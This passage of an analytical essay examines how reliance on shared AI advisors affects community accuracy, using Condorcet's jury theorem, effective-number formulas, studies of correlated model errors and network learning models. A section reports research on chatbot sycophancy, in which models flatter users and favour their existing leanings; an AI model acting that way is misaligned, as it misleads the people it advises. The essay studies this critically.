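where $m = (n+1)/2$ is the smallest possible majority. The philosopher David Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, works this out for three voters who are each right two times in three. Any particular two are right, with the third wrong, 4/27 of the time. There are three such pairs, and all three voters are right 8/27 of the time, so the majority is right 20/27 of the time, or 74 percent. Multiplying the probabilities is only legitimate if the voters are independent. If the three always voted alike, their majority would be right no more often than one of them.

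Suppose a town has 25 local opinion leaders, each right on 70 percent of yes-or-no questions, with independent errors. Someone who follows one leader is right 70 percent of the time, while the majority of the 25 is right about 98 percent of the time. If everyone switches from following one leader to using the same AI advisor, which is right 90 percent of the time, each person makes a third as many mistakes, but they are all wrong on the same 10 percent of questions.

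The 98 percent figure slightly overstates how reliable the leaders are in practice, because nobody in the town consults all 25. A mother benefits from their combined judgement only to the extent that she hears from several of them or sees what most of her neighbours do. She would have to consult nine independent leaders and follow the majority to match the AI.

A mistake that everyone shares is no worse for a farmer's family than one she makes alone, but it can be much worse for the town. If 30 of the town's 100 farmers plant a kind of maize that fails, the other 70 can lend them grain and show them what to plant next year. If all 100 plant it, nobody has grain to lend or a successful crop for others to copy.

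### How many independent sources there are

Real leaders' errors are seldom independent. Suppose $n$ people each estimate how many children run a fever after a vaccine, and each estimate has an error with variance $\sigma^2$. If the average correlation between two people's errors is $r$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr)$$

With independent errors it would be $\sigma^2/n$. The $n$ correlated people are therefore worth as much as

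$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones, which statisticians call the effective number. If $r$ is zero, everybody counts. If $r$ is one, the whole group counts as one person.

With $r = 0.3$, the 25 leaders are equivalent to about three independent leaders, whose majority is right about 78 percent of the time, so the AI is much more accurate. Adding more leaders hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$, which is 3.3 here. The AI is more accurate at any correlation above roughly 0.07.

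The effective number is only a rough guide for votes, because a majority's accuracy depends on more than the average correlation. Suppose two towns each have 25 leaders who are right 70 percent of the time and whose errors have a correlation of about 0.3. The effective-number formula gives a majority in either town a 78 percent chance of being right. In the first town, the leaders think independently about most questions, but on three in ten they all repeat the same newspaper, which is also right 70 percent of the time. Their majority is right about 90 percent of the time. In the second town, half the questions are easy and each leader gets 95 percent of them right, while the other half are misleading and each leader gets only 45 percent right. The majority there is right about 65 percent of the time, less often than a single leader.

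### Can people follow a leader and stay independent?

Estlund argued that Condorcet's argument can hold even when people listen to the same opinion leader, because they will not necessarily make the same mistakes. The theorem requires only that one follower's being right does not make another more likely to be right, so people need not make up their minds in isolation.

He gives an example of a leader who is right 80 percent of the time and two followers who each agree with her 60 percent of the time. Each follower is right 60 percent of the time, and in his table of probabilities both are right 36 percent of the time. The followers are therefore independent of each other, since 36 percent is exactly $0.6 \times 0.6$. If they had deferred to the leader no more than chance, each might have been right only 55 percent of the time. So deference can make individuals more accurate without violating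 independence, which also makes the majority of a large group more accurate.

The followers have to choose well when to defer. If each is right more often than not, Estlund shows that they must be right at least as often as they agree with the leader. Someone who copies a leader who is right 70 percent of the time, on a random seven questions out of ten, is right only

$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58\%$$

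of the time, which falls short. She has to know something about when the leader goes wrong, such as which subjects are his blind spots. People who follow a fallible leader on everything always violate independence. But if people defer wisely, Estlund says, 10,000 voters in 20 factions, each with its own leader, count as at least 9,980 voters and not as 20.

This corrects a common mistake, but I think the independence in the example is less robust than it looks. In Estlund's table, each follower is right 62.5 percent of the time when the leader is right and 50 percent when she is wrong. That alone makes the followers' errors slightly correlated. To cancel the correlation, the table has the followers disagree with each other more than chance would predict when the leader is right, and Estlund admits that it is hard to imagine what would cause this in real life. His second table is meant to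 avoid the problem but doesn't quite do so. When the leader is wrong in that table, each follower is right half the time, so by chance both would be right 25 percent of the time, but his numbers give 23.75 percent.

No other table would work either. If the leader is right with probability $x$, and a follower is right with probability $a$ when the leader is right and $b$ when she is wrong, then two followers with no other connection have a covariance of

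$$x(1-x)(a-b)^2$$

The followers' judgments are uncorrelated only if the leader is always right, or always wrong, or if her being right makes no difference to them. In Estlund's example the correlation is only about 0.01, but it matters in a crowd of 10,000. When the leader is right, the majority is almost certainly right, but when she is wrong, the followers split evenly and the majority is as likely to be wrong as right. The crowd is therefore right about 90 percent of the time instead of nearly always. That is still better than the leader's 80 percent, so Estlund's broader point that wise deference can help a group still holds.

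A simpler reply is that the leaders may share their errors. If they all read the same newspaper, a false story in it could reach every faction through that faction's leader. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call independence "notoriously violated". They prove a theorem with more defensible premises, which implies that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

An AI that all 25 leaders consult could have the same effect as the newspaper. If they relay its answers unchecked, the town has one source, which is right 90 percent of the time. Suppose instead that each leader checks the answers, independently spots 60 percent of the mistakes, and never rejects a correct answer. Each leader is then right 96 percent of the time, and their majority is right about 98.5 percent of the time. If each spots only 40 percent of the mistakes, each is still right 94 percent of the time, but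 the majority is right only about 91.5 percent of the time, because most leaders will usually miss a given mistake. Checking reliably corrects the majority only if more than half of the leaders usually catch the error.

### How often models make the same mistake

People could avoid some shared errors by using different models, provided that the models go wrong on different questions. In the largest test so far, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, with 71 and 349 models, to examine cases where two models were both wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, the two gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent.

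Models from the same company agreed on errors more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This is worrying, because people will tend to choose the most accurate models.

More recent work on narrower subjects has found still more agreement. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models diagnose students' misunderstandings in 100 items from maths tutoring conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the diagnoses human experts had agreed on.

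These figures call for some caution. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the pattern among accurate models, because when the official answer is wrong, good models will agree on the right one and all be marked wrong.

More accurate models also make fewer errors, so shared errors can become much rarer even as the correlation between the models' errors rises. Two models that are each wrong on 30 percent of questions, with an error correlation of 0.3, are both wrong on about 15 percent. If each is wrong on only 5 percent and the correlation is 0.6, both are wrong on about 3 percent.

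What one would like to know is whether models share errors more than local opinion leaders do. The nearest thing to an answer is *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven companies. The models judged pairs of sentences, for instance whether one followed from the other or contradicted it, and Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human answers. In the main test, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so that

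$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

On two similar tests, the nine models counted as 2.3 and 2.5 independent models. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent people, which implies a correlation between people of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. At that correlation, the 25 leaders would count as five to eight independent people, and their majority would be right between 84 and 89 percent of the time, slightly less often than the AI.

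The human figures are probably too favourable. Kohli judged people's answers against the majority human answer, so a mistake most of them shared counted as correct. The people were also strangers labelling sentences, whereas leaders in one town tend to be alike and talk to each other. In Los Molinas, for example, nearly the whole village believed that boiled water was for the sick.

Different villages can make different mistakes. Each of the Korean villages Rogers described settled on its own kind of contraception, so a village that chose badly could have compared its results with its neighbours'. If all the villages consulted the same model, they could all choose badly at once. AI advice may therefore reduce the differences between communities more than the differences within them.

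### When there is no wrong answer

Many requests people make of an AI have no single correct answer, such as wording an apology or naming a shop. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave each of 25 models 100 such requests, 50 times each. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, using software that converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. On a scale where answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, answers from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

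Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are the wrong comparison, because any two answers about iPhone cases will resemble each other more than either resembles a poem. They instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Of those pairs, 20 to 32 percent also scored above 0.8 for similarity, which Jiang and colleagues had treated as strong convergence. Pairs in the original data still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

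Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the original paper's best-known example, in which models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver, but Schaeffer's team found one dominant metaphor, the river, and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers they collected from 15 newer models and in 90.2 percent of a set of the original team's answers, so the models do repeat themselves a great deal on this request. Time was among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried.

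A fair test would compare models with people given the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the original study did not do this. Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, did make the comparison on creative tasks and found that models' responses resembled each other much more than people's did. It is plausible, then, that if everyone in a town asks AI how to word a eulogy, the eulogies will be more alike, which would reduce variety but not misinform anyone.

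### Does it help to ask several models?

A mother who doubts one model's answer might ask another. Kim and colleagues simulated a similar situation in hiring, in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to pick the best quarter of applicants for interviews. About a fifth of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3 percent expected if the firms had picked at random. Some of them were presumably poor candidates whom any careful reader would have rejected, but an applicant whom one model misjudges evidently can't count on another model to get it right.

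A majority vote among models has brought little benefit over using the best one. On questions about Colombian law, the majority of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time and the best single model 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. In Kohli's main test, the majority of nine models scored 72.0 percent and the best model 71.8, and on the other tests the best model beat the majority by several points. Using only one model from each company did not help, because models' errors were almost as closely correlated across companies as within them.

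The comparison with the best model slightly understates the benefit of voting, since an ordinary user doesn't know which model is best for her question. The nine models in Kohli's main test averaged 67.5 percent, so voting beat picking one at random by more than four points.

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. When any of them disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1 percent of the time, so a split is a good reason to ask somebody else. Unanimity is much less reassuring than it looks, because independent models would almost never have been unanimous and wrong. Asking the same model repeatedly is an even weaker check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and maths questions and found that a model's agreement with itself was only a weak sign that it was right. Agreement was least useful for the most consistent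 of the leading models, whose answers were confident but no more accurate.

No method of choosing among models' answers can help when all of them are wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often that happens with 67 models from 21 companies. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2 percent, whereas the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2.3 percent. Chen also proved that the average correlation between pairs cannot determine how often a whole group fails together, which is the same difficulty as with the two towns. The 5.2 percent figure is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems, and some of those may reflect mistakes in the answer key or the grading. When Chen removed the multiple-choice options from a set of graduate-level science questions, all the models were wrong on 12.7 percent of them. That test is closer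 to how people use an AI advisor, since they don't usually give it a list of answers to choose from.

The nurse can be a better check than another model, even though she is wrong more often. Suppose the AI is right 90 percent of the time and the nurse 70 percent, with independent errors. They are both right 63 percent of the time and both wrong 3 percent, so when they agree on a yes-or-no question they are right

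$$\frac{0.63}{0.63 + 0.03} \approx 95\%$$

of the time. Now suppose the mother asks a second AI that is also right 90 percent of the time, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the first one's. (Kohli found that figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.) When the two AIs agree, they are right about 93 percent of the time. The nurse's agreement is slightly more reassuring because she makes different mistakes. If she got her answer from the same AI, her agreement adds nothing.

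### Flattery and convergence

Chatbots are often sycophantic, meaning that they flatter people and favour whatever the user already seems to believe, so people who consult the same model may get different answers. If a mother who distrusts vaccines hears mostly reasons to distrust them, and her neighbour hears mostly reasons to trust them, the AI might make the town's beliefs more divided instead of more alike.

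Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, an experiment with about 1,500 Americans and 30 decisions of the kind economists study, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how much to invest in stocks, or how much tax somebody owed. Each participant faced ten of the decisions and first said which way they were leaning. Then, at random, they either decided straight away or talked it over with a chatbot for up to four minutes. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, with instructions to imitate ordinary consumer products.

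The chatbot was sycophantic, as expected. On average, 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet chatting with it narrowed the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the gap of about 1.03 standard deviations without a chat. The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, and only one task, about what people would pay for coffee, showed even marginal evidence of divergence. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations.

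Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3 percent had predicted that the chatbot would instead push people further apart. They had just answered a question about how sycophantic the chatbot would be, which probably drew their attention to flattery. On the measure that best matches the survey's wording, the convergence was also smaller, at 0.13 standard deviations, but it was still the opposite of what most of them predicted.

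Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the convergence to people expecting some flattery and allowing for it. A mother who knows that the AI usually agrees with her will give little weight to its mild agreement but take mild doubt seriously. Two findings support this. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less. And when the researchers told the chatbot to be more supportive, so that 77 percent of its considerations favoured the participant's leaning, the convergence almost disappeared, presumably because this was more flattery than people were used to. Even then, people's views did not diverge.

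The convergence was also larger when the chatbot stated more facts or raised more opposing considerations, but it was unrelated to how long people chatted. This suggests that people were learning from what the chatbot told them, not just thinking for longer, although these are only correlations.

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. All of them gave more supporting than opposing considerations, but about three quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and sycophancy did not trend upward after 2024. Participants rated the more flattering version of the experiment's chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, so companies may not gain much by adding flattery.

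This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that ordinary AI advice pushes people's views further apart on everyday choices. It is weaker evidence about a vaccine that has become a mark of loyalty in the congregation, since the researchers say that flattery may do more harm where people's identities are involved. If people with different opinions all move towards the same source, they become more accurate when it is right but share its mistake when it is wrong. Average accuracy can therefore improve even as shared mistakes become more common on the questions the AI gets wrong.

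### Can personalised answers make one model act like many?

An AI advisor can give a mother an answer about asthma and her neighbour an answer about pregnancy. Perhaps one model that varies its answers this way could replace many independent advisors, but that depends on why the answers differ.

Split the error in person $i$'s answer into two parts:

$$e_i = c + u_i$$

Here $c$ is the error that everyone gets from the model, and $u_i$ is the error specific to person $i$. Suppose the model's estimate of how many children in a thousand run a fever has a typical error (standard deviation) of 20, which all its users share. Then 25 users count as one source. Now suppose flattery adds a separate error to each person's answer, also typically 20. The correlation between any two answers falls to 0.5, and the 25 users count as about two sources, although nobody has learned anything new. Each answer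 is worse, and if the users pooled their answers, the errors from flattery would mostly average out and leave the original shared error. A higher effective number is good only if the individual answers stay about as accurate as before.

Facts about the user are more valuable. If the mother mentions her daughter's asthma, the AI can give her a better answer than a generic one. But she already knew about the asthma, so the only new part of the answer is the model's information about asthma and vaccines, which it will also apply to every other child with asthma. If that information is wrong, the error will be repeated for all of those children, though not for others.

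One model could act like several sources only if it based its answers to different people on different evidence. An AI that consulted each clinic's records, or each village's harvest data, could make different mistakes in different places, much as local opinion leaders do.

Personalisation may also make shared mistakes harder to notice. Two mothers who compare their vaccine advice and find identical sentences can guess that it came from the same source. But if one answer discusses asthma and the other pregnancy, each in a tone that suits the reader, the mothers may mistake the same advice for two separate opinions. For the same reason, it would be harder to spot that someone had deliberately steered a model.

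## What happens when AI learns from the communities it advises

The examples so far have treated an AI's accuracy as fixed, but it can change, because companies train AI models partly on what people write, and people increasingly write what an AI has told them. A mother who asks an AI about the new vaccine may repeat its answer in a parents' forum, and a later version of the model may then learn it as something mothers believe. The nurse is in a similar loop, since what she tells the congregation comes back to her as what everyone says. It is hard to guess whether such a loop improves or worsens a community's beliefs. In 2026 economists published three models that bear on this question, two of which build on a much older model of people who learn by talking to each other.

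### Averaging other people's estimates

In the model that Morris DeGroot described in 1974, everyone starts with an estimate of something, such as how many children in 1,000 run a fever after a vaccine. In each round, everyone replaces her estimate with a weighted average of her contacts' estimates and her own. If $T_{ij}$ is the weight that person $i$ gives to person $j$, and each person's weights add up to 1, then

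$$p_i(t+1) = \sum_j T_{ij}\, p_j(t)$$

Suppose the mother's first estimate is 200 and the nurse's is 100. The mother weights the two estimates equally, while the nurse gives her own a weight of 0.8 and the mother's 0.2. After one round the mother is at 150 and the nurse at 120. After two they are at 135 and 126, and they eventually agree on about 129, which is 2/7 of the mother's first estimate plus 5/7 of the nurse's. These fractions measure the two women's influence, which depends on how much each listens to the other, not on who is right.

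People in this model are naive. In the second round, the mother treats the nurse's 120 as new information, although it is partly based on her own 200. Some evidence suggests that real people make this mistake too. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) found in an experiment that learning from others improved people's accuracy twice as much in sparse networks as in dense ones, where the same information can reach a person by more routes.

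Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked when such naive people still arrive at the truth. They assumed that each person's first estimate is the truth plus an independent error that is zero on average. They proved that as the population grows, its consensus converges on the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks to zero. Otherwise, that person's error continues to affect the consensus, however many other people there are. Like the jury theorem, the result doesn't cover errors that everyone shares from the start. Golub and Jackson also showed that how quickly people agree is unrelated to whether they are right.

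If everyone gives an AI advisor at least a tenth of their attention, it has at least a tenth of the influence, however large the crowd, which seems to violate the condition. But an AI that starts out as an average of many people's estimates adds no error of its own, and its influence belongs to the people it learned from. The important questions are therefore whose beliefs it learns and how often it relearns them.

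### An AI that trains on its users

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, added such an AI to DeGroot's model. They call it an aggregator, meaning a source that combines many people's beliefs into one signal and sends it back to them. In each round, the aggregator takes a weighted average of what people currently believe:

$$m(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, p_i(t)$$

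The training weight $\alpha_i$ is larger for people who write more or whose writing is easier to collect. The AI's output $a$ then moves part of the way towards this average:

$$a(t+1) = \rho\, a(t) + (1-\rho)\, m(t)$$

A low $\rho$ means fast retraining, because the AI keeps little of its old output. People still listen to each other, but they now give the AI a weight of $\beta_i$:

$$p_i(t+1) = (1-\beta_i)\sum_j T_{ij}\, p_j(t) + \beta_i\, a(t)$$

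In the first round, people talk only to each other, while the AI computes its first average from their original estimates. Everyone ends up with the same belief. The learning gap is the distance between that belief and the plain average of all the original estimates, which is the best estimate anyone could make from the community's information.

Acemoglu and colleagues study the AI's effect in a community divided into two "islands", a majority and a minority. Suppose the majority is twice as large ($\pi = 2$) and people are four times as likely to have a tie to someone on their own island as to someone on the other ($h = 4$). A member of the majority then gives 8/9 of her attention to her own side, and a member of the minority gives 2/3. The majority starts with a belief of 1 and the minority with 0, so the final belief equals the weight given to the majority's information. Ideally, that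 weight would be 0.667, since two thirds of the people belong to the majority. Suppose everyone gives half their weight to the AI ($\beta = 0.5$) and the AI replaces half its output each round ($\rho = 0.5$).

| | Final belief | Learning gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.667 | 0 |
| No AI | 0.750 | 0.083 |
| AI with majority-heavy training (α = 0.9) | 0.854 | 0.187 |
| AI with representative training (α = 0.667) | 0.692 | 0.026 |

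Here $\alpha$ is the total training weight on the majority. Without AI, the majority has too much influence because the minority listens to it more than it listens to the minority. An AI with representative training removes about two thirds of that error, while one that learns mostly from the majority more than doubles it. With these numbers, the paper's general formula reduces to

$$\text{final belief} = \frac{9}{13}\,\alpha + \frac{4}{13}\times 0.750$$

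so the AI narrows the gap when $\alpha$ is between about 0.51 and 0.75, and widens it otherwise.

Even representative training doesn't bring the community to 0.667. The AI's first output matches the evidence exactly, but after one round of talk the majority believes 0.889, the minority believes 0.333, and the population average has risen to 0.704. The AI retrains on these beliefs, so its output drifts from the evidence toward the community's opinion, moving to 0.685, then 0.690, and settling at 0.692.

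### How fast is too fast

A designer who knew all these numbers could choose good training weights. The paper's main theorem is about a designer who doesn't know how segregated the community is or how much each group relies on the AI, and who wants weights that narrow the gap in every case. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that there is a threshold for $\rho$, which is at least one half. Above it, when retraining is slow, a range of weights works in every case, but below it practically none does.

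The theorem's negative result depends on the two islands relying on the AI to different degrees. When they rely on it equally, the final belief always lies between $\alpha$ and the belief they would have reached without AI, so representative training helps at any retraining speed. If the majority give the AI a weight of 0.1 and the minority give it 0.9, with representative training and the other numbers unchanged, the final belief is 0.752, slightly worse than without AI. The majority mostly keep their own opinions, which make up two thirds of the training data, and the minority absorb those opinions through the AI. If the majority are the heavy users instead, the final belief is 0.651 and the minority have slightly too much influence. People who rely less on the AI therefore gain influence over people who rely on it more. Slower retraining reduces this effect. At $\rho = 0.9$, the final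 belief in the first case falls from 0.752 to 0.704.

The theorem also allows for extreme segregation. It covers communities whose homophily ranges from just over $2\pi$ to more than $20\pi$, although the authors note that these bounds are convenient rather than necessary. With a majority twice the size of the minority, the top of the range is at least $h = 40$, where majority members give 99 percent of their attention to their own side. For homophily between 4 and 40, the paper's formulas put the threshold at about 0.98, so the AI could safely replace only about 2 percent of its output per round.

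Whether real AIs retrain faster than that depends on how long a round is. In the theoretical model, a round is the time people take to fully revise their beliefs in response to their friends' beliefs. If that takes a week, an AI that replaces half its output in a year has a $\rho$ of about 0.987, which is slow enough. If it takes a month, $\rho$ is about 0.94, which is too fast. I know of no measurement of how fast people revise their beliefs in this way or how fast AIs replace their output, so the theorem is best read as a warning that a more up-to-date AI can be worse, not as a finding about current AIs.

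Giving the minority extra weight in training can correct for the majority's influence, but the result depends on how segregated the community is. Suppose the designer sets $\alpha$ to 0.4 and everyone gives the AI a weight of 0.1, again with $\rho = 0.5$. At $h = 4$, this improves the final belief from 0.750 to 0.659, which is almost ideal. In a community with no segregation, where people would have reached 0.667 on their own, the AI lowers the final belief to 0.622. At $h = 40$, it moves the final belief from 0.794 to 0.528, a slightly larger error in the opposite direction, because the islands rarely communicate and the AI is the main link between them, so its slant dominates. An AI that leans heavily towards the majority, with $\alpha$ above $\pi^2/(\pi^2+1)$ (0.8 here), always makes learning worse if both islands rely on it equally, and the harm grows as segregation rises.

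### One AI for everyone or one for each subject

The paper also compares the global AI with local aggregators, such as newspapers, professional bodies, local associations and specialised AI models. A nurse who hears from most of the mothers in her church and passes on what she learns is close to being a local aggregator.

This version has two topics. The majority has first-hand information about one and the minority about the other. Each topic has its own aggregator, which trains only on the island with first-hand information about that topic. That island also relies on the aggregator more than the other island does. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that local aggregators improve learning on both topics at any retraining speed, compared with having no aggregator, and that replacing them with a single global aggregator makes learning worse on at least one topic.

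The same two islands show how large the difference can be. Suppose people give their own island's aggregator a weight of 0.5 and the other one 0.25. The true answer on both topics is 1, and people who know nothing about a topic start at 0.

| | Topic the majority knows | Topic the minority knows |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 1 |
| No aggregator | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| One global AI, representative training | 0.692 | 0.308 |
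| Two local aggregators | 0.915 | 0.717 |

The argument for keeping the nurse depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The global AI's results on the two topics always add up to 1, so any gain on one is an equal loss on the other. That happens because people who know nothing about a topic start by believing zero, and others average in their zeros as though they were evidence. A mother who has never grown maize would normally say nothing about the yield, rather than tell farmers it is zero. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) studies a version of DeGroot's model in which only some people start with information. Uninformed people don't pull everyone towards zero in that version, but their presence can still mean that the final belief reflects only a fraction of what people knew, because a piece of information counts for more if more of the network lies closest to it.

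The theorem also assumes that the global AI uses the same training weights for every topic, so it would not apply to a single model that gave more weight to nurses on vaccines and to farmers on maize. The word "local" is therefore a little misleading, since the advantage comes from learning from people who know the subject, wherever they live.

The benefit of a local aggregator also disappears if it learns from the wrong people. If the aggregator for the majority's topic trained only on the minority, and everyone gave it a weight of 0.5, the final belief on that topic would be 0.231, far worse than the 0.750 they would have reached without it. Something like this seems to have happened in Los Molinas, where the housewives whom others copied reflected the village's beliefs about boiled water rather than the health worker's knowledge of germs. A nurse in a church is better placed, because she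 has medical training and hears from the mothers. Under this model, losing a leader who only reflects her neighbours' opinions would do little harm.

### If new evidence keeps arriving

Slow retraining does so well in these examples because everyone gets one piece of evidence before the first conversation and none afterwards. A representative AI that never retrained would preserve the original estimates and lead everyone to exactly 0.667. In real life, mothers keep getting new evidence as they see how vaccinated children get on, so an old summary goes out of date.

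Even a little new evidence removes the permanent learning gap. Suppose that in each round, after listening to her friends and the AI, every person also moves a tenth of the way towards the truth because of what she has seen herself. Nobody's error can then be more than nine tenths of the largest error in the previous round, and the AI's error is an average of past errors. All the errors therefore shrink towards zero, whatever the training weights are. The AI can still speed this up or slow it down, which matters a great deal to a mother who has to decide this month.

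Real models also learn from sources other than current opinion, including textbooks, trial reports and corrections from paid experts. Suppose the AI gives a small fixed weight to a medical record that never changes. In the long run everyone comes to believe what is in the record, because it is the only source that never moves towards the others. The feedback loop therefore does no lasting harm if the record is right, but if the record is wrong, everyone ends up wrong, whatever the community originally knew. Real communities have several such sources and don't talk forever, so this is too strong as a prediction, but it suggests that errors in the records might matter more than the loop.

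The two-island model therefore fits best for questions where people gain experience slowly and nobody keeps good records. Many of the questions people ask a local opinion leader are of this kind, such as whether a clinic treats people respectfully.

### When errors grow and when they die out

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, follow the size of people's errors instead of their beliefs. Let $e_t$ be the average error in the community and $q_t$ the AI's error. In the long run, their model comes down to two equations:

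$$e_{t+1} = m\,e_t + b\,q_t$$

$$q_{t+1} = \gamma\,q_t + (1-\gamma)\,e_t$$

The number $m$ measures how much of their existing error people pass on to each other, and $b$ measures how much of the AI's error reaches them. When the AI retrains, its new error is a mixture of its old error and the community's.

It takes only a few lines to work out when errors die out. Suppose that neither error is currently larger than some number $M$. Next round, the community's error is at most $(m+b)M$. The AI's error is still at most $M$, since it is an average of two numbers no larger than $M$. One round later, the AI has averaged in the community's smaller error, so its own is at most

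$$\bigl(\gamma + (1-\gamma)(m+b)\bigr)M$$

If $m+b$ is less than 1, this is less than $M$, and both errors keep shrinking by at least a fixed proportion every two rounds. If $m+b$ is more than 1, the same argument in reverse shows that both errors grow. The condition for errors to die out is therefore

$$m + b < 1$$

Bos and Bosi reach the same boundary by a different method. The boundary doesn't depend on $\gamma$, the share of old data in the training set, so retraining speed affects how fast errors grow or shrink, but not which of the two happens.

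The paper breaks the two numbers down further:

$$m = (1-\delta)(1-\mu)A \qquad b = (1-\delta)\,\mu\,(1-\kappa)$$

Here $\delta$ is the share of errors that people catch or forget, $\mu$ is the share of their information that comes from AI, and $A$ is how strongly people magnify errors by sharing them (the paper writes it as $\alpha$). The filtering term $\kappa$ is the share of the AI's error that a regulator removes before it reaches anyone. Setting $m+b$ equal to 1 gives the least filtering that keeps errors from growing:

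$$\kappa^* = 1 - \frac{1 - A(1-\delta)(1-\mu)}{(1-\delta)\,\mu}$$

The paper gives the same formula and concludes that, in communities that would keep their errors under control without AI, greater reliance on AI requires more filtering. The formula doesn't support that conclusion. In such communities, $A(1-\delta)$ and $1-\delta$ are both less than 1. Without a filter, $m+b$ is a weighted average of the two, so it is also less than 1. $\kappa^*$ is therefore below zero however much people use AI, and no filtering is needed.

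Errors can grow only where people already magnify them faster than they catch them. More AI helps there, because its answers replace gossip that would have magnified the error. Suppose people catch a fifth of errors ($\delta = 0.2$) and sharing magnifies the rest by half ($A = 1.5$). Without AI, errors grow by 20 percent a round. If a quarter of people's information comes from AI, $m+b$ is 1.1, and a regulator would have to filter out half of the AI's error. If half of it comes from AI, $m+b$ is exactly 1, and no filtering is needed.

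This is too kind to AI, because the AI in these equations makes no new mistakes of its own. Bos and Bosi also consider an AI with a constant error $q$ that retraining never changes. If $m$ is less than 1, the community's error then settles at

$$e^* = \frac{b\,q}{1-m}$$

With $A = 1$, $\delta = 0.2$ and no filtering, the community takes on half of the AI's error when a quarter of its information comes from AI, and two thirds when half does. A persistent flaw in a widely used model therefore does more damage as people use the model more, although the community's error stays bounded. Filtering out half the flaw halves the damage.

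More AI could also make errors grow if it leads people to check less. Bos and Bosi add a version of their model in which checking takes effort and people check less when AI is more common or less accurate. Suppose $A$ is 1.2. Without AI, if people catch a fifth of errors, errors shrink by 4 percent a round. If half of people's information comes from AI and they catch only a twentieth, $m+b$ is 1.045, so errors grow. The result depends on how much less people check, which the paper assumes rather than measures.

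The equations are also only an approximation for beliefs close to the truth, so they can show that small errors would start to grow but not how large they would get. And because the equations measure the size of errors but not their direction, one mother's overestimate of the risk of fever cannot cancel out another's underestimate, although it can in DeGroot's model.

### When people stop finding things out

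If a community needs new evidence to keep its beliefs accurate, somebody has to collect it. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) argues that good AI advice could remove people's reason to do so.

A good decision takes both general knowledge, such as how vaccines work, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as a daughter's asthma. People usually learn the two together. A mother who spends an evening reading about asthma and vaccines does it for her daughter, but she also learns things that are useful to other mothers. She has no private reason to care about that benefit to others. If an AI tells her what to do about her daughter, she can skip the reading, and the other mothers lose what she would have told them.

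In the model, the stock of general knowledge $X$ is a precision, which means that it is higher when people are less uncertain. It grows when people learn and decays because the world changes:

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + E_t} + \Sigma^2$$

$E_t$ is what this period's learning adds, and $\Sigma^2$ measures how fast old knowledge goes out of date. If $\Sigma^2$ is 0.1 and $X$ is 2, the community has to add 0.5 every period to keep $X$ at 2. If people start relying on AI and add only 0.2, $X$ falls to 1.80 after one period and would eventually settle at 1.32.

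The stock of general knowledge would fall further, because as it shrinks, people gain less from learning, so they learn less and add even less to it. For example, a mother gains more from working out the details of her daughter's asthma if someone understands how the vaccine affects asthma.

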